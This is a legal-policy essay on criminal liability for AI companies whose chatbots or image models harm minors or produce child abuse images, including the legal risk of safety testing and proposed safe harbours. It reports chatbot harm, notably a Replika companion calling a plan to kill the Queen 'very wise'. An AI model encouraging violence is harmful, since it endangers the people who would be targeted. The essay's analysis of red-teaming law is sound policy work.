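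In 2020 Singapore's highest court dealt with a related problem in a contract dispute between users of automatic trading programs. It looked to the state of mind of the person who had written the relevant program. A court taking the same approach to a chatbot would ask what the team behind the classifier knew and decided. If its members knew that nine in ten flagged accounts belonged to minors and decided that nothing would happen to those accounts, they made a decision about the girl before she signed up, and that looks at least reckless. If only one flagged account in three belonged to a minor, the flag alone would be poor evidence that the company knew her age, but it might still be a reason to check.

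A company that uses the flag has a weaker excuse. If its software uses the girl's score to show her advertisements for teenagers, the company can hardly claim that it had no idea how old she was. An engineer who reads in a summary that the system flagged 4,200 sexual conversations with probable minors last week knows about the tendency without reading any of them. That could be enough under the GUARD Act, but it would not show knowledge of a particular girl's age.

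Counting a classifier's unread flags as knowledge would give operators another reason not to build one, but not counting them would let operators build classifiers and ignore the results. A legislature could avoid both problems by requiring the classifier and penalising an operator that left a serious flag unreviewed for, say, 48 hours. An operator with 600 serious flags a day would need six reviewers if each could handle 100 a day. A record of when the flag appeared and when somebody opened it would serve as evidence, so nobody would have to decide what the company knew.

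### Florida investigates OpenAI

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns a mass shooting, not harm to a child user. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced it on April 21, 2026, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the alleged gunman in a 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed two people. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The legal theory, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), is that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it.

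ChatGPT isn't a person, and OpenAI did not write its messages in the way a person would have. Aiding a crime normally requires an intention to help bring it about, which is about as far from strict liability as criminal law gets. Krook discusses a British case with the same difficulty. Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who had written this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability.

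Unless someone at OpenAI knew what Ikner was planning, prosecutors would need other evidence of intent. Releasing a product with known faults may be reckless, but it is not the same as intending a customer to commit murder. The subpoenas at least cover relevant evidence: OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as organisation charts and a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT.

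In September, Uthmeier said that his office was examining how far executives were involved and asked, "How aware were they", according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). News reports that month described the investigation as continuing and mentioned no charges. The latest reported step was in the state's separate civil suit. Rohrer reported on September 29 that Uthmeier had made a new filing seeking to prevent OpenAI development.

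Uthmeier has also proposed a law that would make a company criminally liable if it owned, controlled or distributed an AI product involved in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The law would target companies with "practical control" over design, training, deployment or safety settings, a standard that resembles the Canadian test in the refuse case. Punishments would include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in Florida.

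The reported outline of the Florida bill mentions no mental state. If the final bill doesn't either, it would go further than statutory rape laws do, because a company could be guilty of a crime that nobody there knew its system was helping with. But The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office had not released the full text, and legislators will probably not consider it before the regular session in March.

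### An argument for strict liability offences

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues for strict liability offences against developers. He focuses mainly on AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people online who may not know what they are helping with. He asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker could each be guilty in five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. One outcome is clear guilt, ten depend on what the person knew or intended, and in nine the party escapes liability. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of those nine outcomes concern the AI agent, which Krook does not think anyone should prosecute.

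He proposes strict liability where AI agents create "systemic risks", meaning large and often irreversible harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. He models this on chemical manufacturing, where companies are strictly liable for pollution that endangers the public. He argues that such rules make companies more vigilant, deter others and put the risk on the business that creates it. He concedes that people still find ways round AI safeguards after two decades of research, and that developers can say they are already trying to prevent this.

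The argument only partly covers harm to minors. Krook defines systemic risks by contrast with harm to individual users, so one girl's injury would not qualify, although a fault that affected hundreds of thousands of teenagers might. He also says that developers could be responsible for "not putting in place proper safeguards", which sounds closer to negligence, or to Canada's due diligence defence, than to liability regardless of the care a developer took. The argument is a reasonable one for making developers prove what care they took, but it gives little support to convicting a developer that did everything it should have.

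### Stigma, prison and the size of the fine

A conviction can do a company more damage than the fine. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005, too late to save the accounting firm. A chatbot company convicted of a sexual offence against a child could likewise lose customers, lenders and government contracts. That might be fitting for a company that knew what its chatbot was doing, but it would be far too harsh for one whose good filter failed once. If courts regularly convicted careful companies, people would also learn to ignore convictions of companies that deserved them.

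A legislature that wants prison sentences must apply the law to individuals because, as Uthmeier told reporters, you "can't lock up a company behind bars". *Park* shows that a law can hold executives criminally liable for a violation they did not know about, but the offence in that case was a misdemeanour. Tennessee's original bill, which expressly applied to individuals, would have exposed an engineer to at least 15 years in prison.

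If an offence carries no prison term, the case for making it criminal depends largely on whether a criminal penalty deters better than a civil one. Meta's $18 billion civil settlement with the states equals the maximum GUARD Act fine for 72,000 offences, each of which a prosecutor would have to prove to the higher criminal standard. For a large company, then, the claim that civil penalties can deter as well as criminal ones is mostly right, though civil penalties can deter even more.

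Criminal law still has some advantages. Prosecutors can use a grand jury to demand documents before they charge anyone. The original GUARD Act gave the U.S. attorney general subpoena powers for civil investigations, but the committee removed them, so a criminal investigation might be the easier way to obtain a company's test results. Prosecutors can also charge the person who made the decision. A company pays civil penalties with its shareholders' money, and the executive responsible may have moved to another job by then. The threat of personal prosecution could well deter an executive from launching a romantic mode despite an estimate that many users classified as adults are children. But a recklessness standard already covers that case, so prosecutors would not need strict liability.

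## AI-generated child abuse images and the problem of lawful testing

Under most of the rules described so far, a company that tests its system risks creating evidence against itself. Testing whether an image model will produce sexual images of children can itself be a crime. Many countries forbid making or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones, and make no clear exception for safety work. If the model generates such an image during a test, the tester has made a forbidden image, even though they hoped the model would refuse.

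The problem these tests could reduce is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives this as a rise of 26,385 percent, which implies 13 videos the year before.

British ministers have accepted that the law hindered testing. The UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office wrote in November 2025, describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing, or at serious legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) points out that, as a result, nobody could act against the images until someone had made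 and shared them.

### Testers under US federal law

American companies and researchers have no federal protection for such tests, as Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Federal law covers computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real child. A separate offence covers obscene images of children, even children who do not exist, and producing such an image carries at least five years in prison.

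Prosecutors must prove knowledge for these offences, as they have had to against distributors since *X-Citement Video*, so liability is not strict. Among AI developers, this requirement mainly protects those that never test their models, because they don't know what the models will produce. A tester who has looked at the output has that knowledge, and a good motive is not a defence.

Federal law offers a narrow defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It suits a person who finds an image by accident, but not a tester. Suppose a model produces an illegal image once in 500 attempts, on average. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts should expect two such images and has about a one-in-three chance of getting three or more. To stay under the limit, the tester would have to stop after the second image, just when the test had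 begun to show a problem. The defence covers possession but not production.

In October 2026, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home, provided the images show no real person and never leave the house. The decision helps companies very little, because a developer's servers are not a home and a tester cannot be sure in advance that an image will not resemble a real child. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling narrow by design and argues that British law has nothing like it.

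Fear of prosecution has discouraged at least some testing. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, told Mithani that it would do more testing of its own if it knew which parts were legally risky. It relies instead on partners with authority to hold the material, and waiting for their feedback slows its engineers down. Still, several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to principles that include testing for abuse images, and Anthropic says its own experts test for child exploitation material. Companies rarely explain how they test, so it is hard to know how much testing they leave out.

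Prosecutors have little reason to charge an honest tester, so the danger may be smaller than feared. Still, a company lawyer can't promise an employee that no prosecutor will ever bring charges. Developers can remove abuse images from their training data, but early research that Mithani describes suggests that this may not be enough, so they would still need to check the finished model.

### American proposals for a safe harbour

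Arkansas and some other states have exempted this kind of testing from their possession laws, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that would protect testers from them. A quicker option would be a public letter from the Justice Department promising not to prosecute. The department did something similar in 2022 for security researchers who break into computer systems in good faith. But a later administration could withdraw such a promise, and an executive order would have the same weakness.

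Someone who wants the images could claim to be testing. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but someone could still set up a company and employ himself, so a legislature should probably also require testers to register before they start. She has also met the political objection that Congress should be punishing large technology companies, not helping them. That objection seems misplaced, because permission to test only gives a company the chance to find faults that it ought to fix.

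OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks states for a safe harbour covering good-faith detection, reporting, preservation of evidence and safety testing, and asks for federal protection for tests that involve images. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed the plan as "a meaningful step". OpenAI has an obvious interest in the protection, though it concedes that the safe harbour should not shield "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Testers need a safe harbour because their tests may be unlawful, so a statute that excluded all unlawful conduct could exclude the tests it was meant to protect. It should instead exclude conduct that would be unlawful for some reason other than the test.

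Pfefferkorn repeated her call in a 2026 opinion piece, after a scandal over sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok generated. According to Newser, she wrote that Congress should hold hearings immediately. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees about the law but doubts that xAI much wants a safer model. That doubt is reasonable, because legal permission to test would not make a company run tests if it preferred not to know the results.

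Congress does not seem to have passed any such protection, though two other bills address related problems. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Office of Senator John Cornyn, 2025) announced a bill to encourage developers to find, remove and report known abuse images in their training data, which is different from testing what a finished model produces. The other bill would protect cloud companies that store abuse images for the police. It applies only to vendors that meet security requirements and have a contract with a law enforcement agency, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), and it went from the Senate to the House in May 2026. Senators were evidently willing to protect people who must handle this material, as long as the law identifies them precisely.

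### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has gone further, at least in legislation. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or was built or adapted to do so. Ministers may authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, and could also authorise civil servants, according to the Home Office memorandum.

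The defence can cover more than images of children. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that ministers widened an earlier version to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming, which a chatbot could give.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The fees could matter to a small developer, which may have no other lawful way to test its model. Ministers can also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. The Act leaves the conditions to be set later, and the government planned to ask a group of experts how to protect the data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers who have to see the results.

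Ministers have had the power to make these rules since June 29, 2026, but the defence does not exist until they make regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. No regulations seem to have appeared by early December, so a British tester whose model produces an illegal image today is no better protected than before the Act.

Since the same date, companies have been more exposed in one respect, because a general provision of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes a company guilty of an offence that a senior manager commits while acting within his or her authority. This adds to the narrower British test described earlier, based on the company's controlling mind. A head of safety who ordered unauthorised tests could now make the company guilty as well.

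The Act also contains an offence, not yet in force, of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. In its factsheet, the government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and says it is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. Someone charged with possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if he proves that he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A researcher who collects suspicious models to study them could not use that defence, because she suspected them. She would have to become an authorised tester or prove a separate defence, that she acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

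### The German study

British and American testers worry about making an illegal image themselves, but a provider may also be liable when a user makes one. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines that question under German law. Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately generates abuse images. They then varied features of the scenario one at a time, such as the safeguards, the terms of use and whether the provider stored the results. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the scenarios separately, then met with the computer scientists to settle their disagreements.

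They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. In a company, that person is normally the legal representative, since German criminal law does not punish companies. The offence requires intent, so negligence is not enough.

In German criminal law, intent includes conditional intent, which is wider than the everyday meaning. A person has conditional intent if he foresees that a crime may well result from what he does and accepts that outcome, even if he would prefer that it didn't happen. If he seriously trusts that it won't happen, he is at most negligent. Suppose two developers both know that image models can produce abuse images. One installs good safeguards, tests them as far as the law allows and believes that they work. The other expects some users to make abuse images but releases the model without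 safeguards because adding them would delay the launch. Only the second has conditional intent. Conditional intent is close to American recklessness, though a German prosecutor must show that the developer accepted the result and did not merely ignore the risk.

Few developers write down what they accept, so a court would have to infer it from what they did. The table shows how the main features affect the case.

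| Feature | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art safeguards when the user gets access | Aiding and abetting is unlikely |
| No safeguards, or outdated ones | May show that the provider accepted the risk |
| Nudity as a stated purpose of the model | Helps to prove intent |
| Terms of use that forbid abuse images | No protection, and may show that the provider foresaw the risk |
| Stored outputs | No liability for storage without actual knowledge, or if the provider acts without delay once it knows |
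| Selling users' histories while aware of abuse images in them | The provider may be a main offender, for distribution |

If a provider's terms of use forbid abuse images, the ban can be used as evidence that the provider foresaw them. This is harsh, and a court should give the ban little weight, since nearly every careful provider has one. Expertise can also count against a provider, because someone who understands image models will find it harder to claim he trusted that nobody would misuse one.

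The safeguards on a downloadable model must be state of the art on the day someone downloads it, not the day it was published. A researcher who put a model in a permanent archive three years ago may be unable to update it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore recommend that providers host their models, so that they can improve the safeguards and cut off users.

The study gives the opinion of four lawyers, and others might disagree. It found no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI, but it describes a 1998 case against the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German branch. A Munich court gave him a two-year suspended sentence because customers had reached child abuse images through the company's service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year. The study's scenarios all involve a user who wants the images, so they don't settle whether a company's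 own tester would commit an offence.

### Is a provider worse off for having looked?

Suppose a provider searches the images its users have stored and finds 400 illegal ones. If it removes them that day, the German rule on storage still protects it. If its moderators are busy and the images stay up for a month, it has knowingly stored 400 illegal images, while a competitor that never searched has done nothing wrong under that rule. Searching puts a provider in a worse legal position only if it fails to act on what it finds, but it does commit the provider to the expense of acting.

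The search also shows that the safeguards don't work. If the provider leaves them unchanged, a prosecutor can argue that it accepted the next 400 images. The same argument can be made against the competitor, because having no safeguards or monitoring may itself suggest that it accepted the risk. Conditional intent therefore removes much of the advantage that the storage rule gives to a provider that doesn't look. The storage rule may also protect AI providers less than the study assumes. It covers information that users provide, and a court might decide that an image composed by the provider's own model doesn't qualify.

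The American duty to report also depends on knowledge. An online service that learns of apparent child abuse images must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse, and keep the evidence for a year. A large service that wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. Federal law does not require services to search for such images. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* explains that inspecting prompts or outputs may give a company knowledge, and with it duties it would otherwise not have.

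Congress largely protects services from lawsuits and criminal charges over the reports they make and the evidence they keep. This protection works fairly well for a service that stores photographs, because the service is reporting a user. An AI provider's report may also show that its own model made the image. If the image came from one of the provider's own tests, a literal reading of the law might require it to report its own employee.

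Under rules that the British regulator Ofcom completed in November 2026, large platforms will have to search for abuse images, including new ones, in content that users share publicly. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. A platform under such a duty would gain nothing by not looking. The rules would not cover images that a user generates and keeps private, but ministers have a separate power to extend online safety duties to AI services and must report on their progress by the end of December.

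### What a strict rule would need

If a legislature made developers liable, without proof of knowledge, for every abuse image their public models produce, developers would have a strong reason to find failures before release. But generating such images to test a model would remain a crime. Cautious developers might stop their models from depicting people at all, while others would release theirs without this testing. A strict rule on outputs therefore needs an express permission to test, which should specify who may test, how they must secure the images and when they must destroy them.

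The law also needs to protect the results of honest testing. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 times to make a model produce illegal images and gets 12. Prosecutors should not be able to charge the developer with making those images, or use them as evidence against it if it repairs the model before release. If it releases the model unchanged, they should be able to use the results to prove that it knew the model could produce such images. Otherwise, a developer could test a model, learn that it was dangerous and sell it anyway, and prosecutors could not use the test results against it.

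Even a repaired model may fail occasionally. If the developer makes another 10,000 attempts and gets no illegal images, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300. A legislature that wants developers to keep testing should let them offer their results as proof of due diligence, at least in a criminal case.

Permission to test should also take effect before the liability does. British ministers have had the power to authorise testers since June, but until they use it, developers there still risk committing a crime when they test whether their models are safe.
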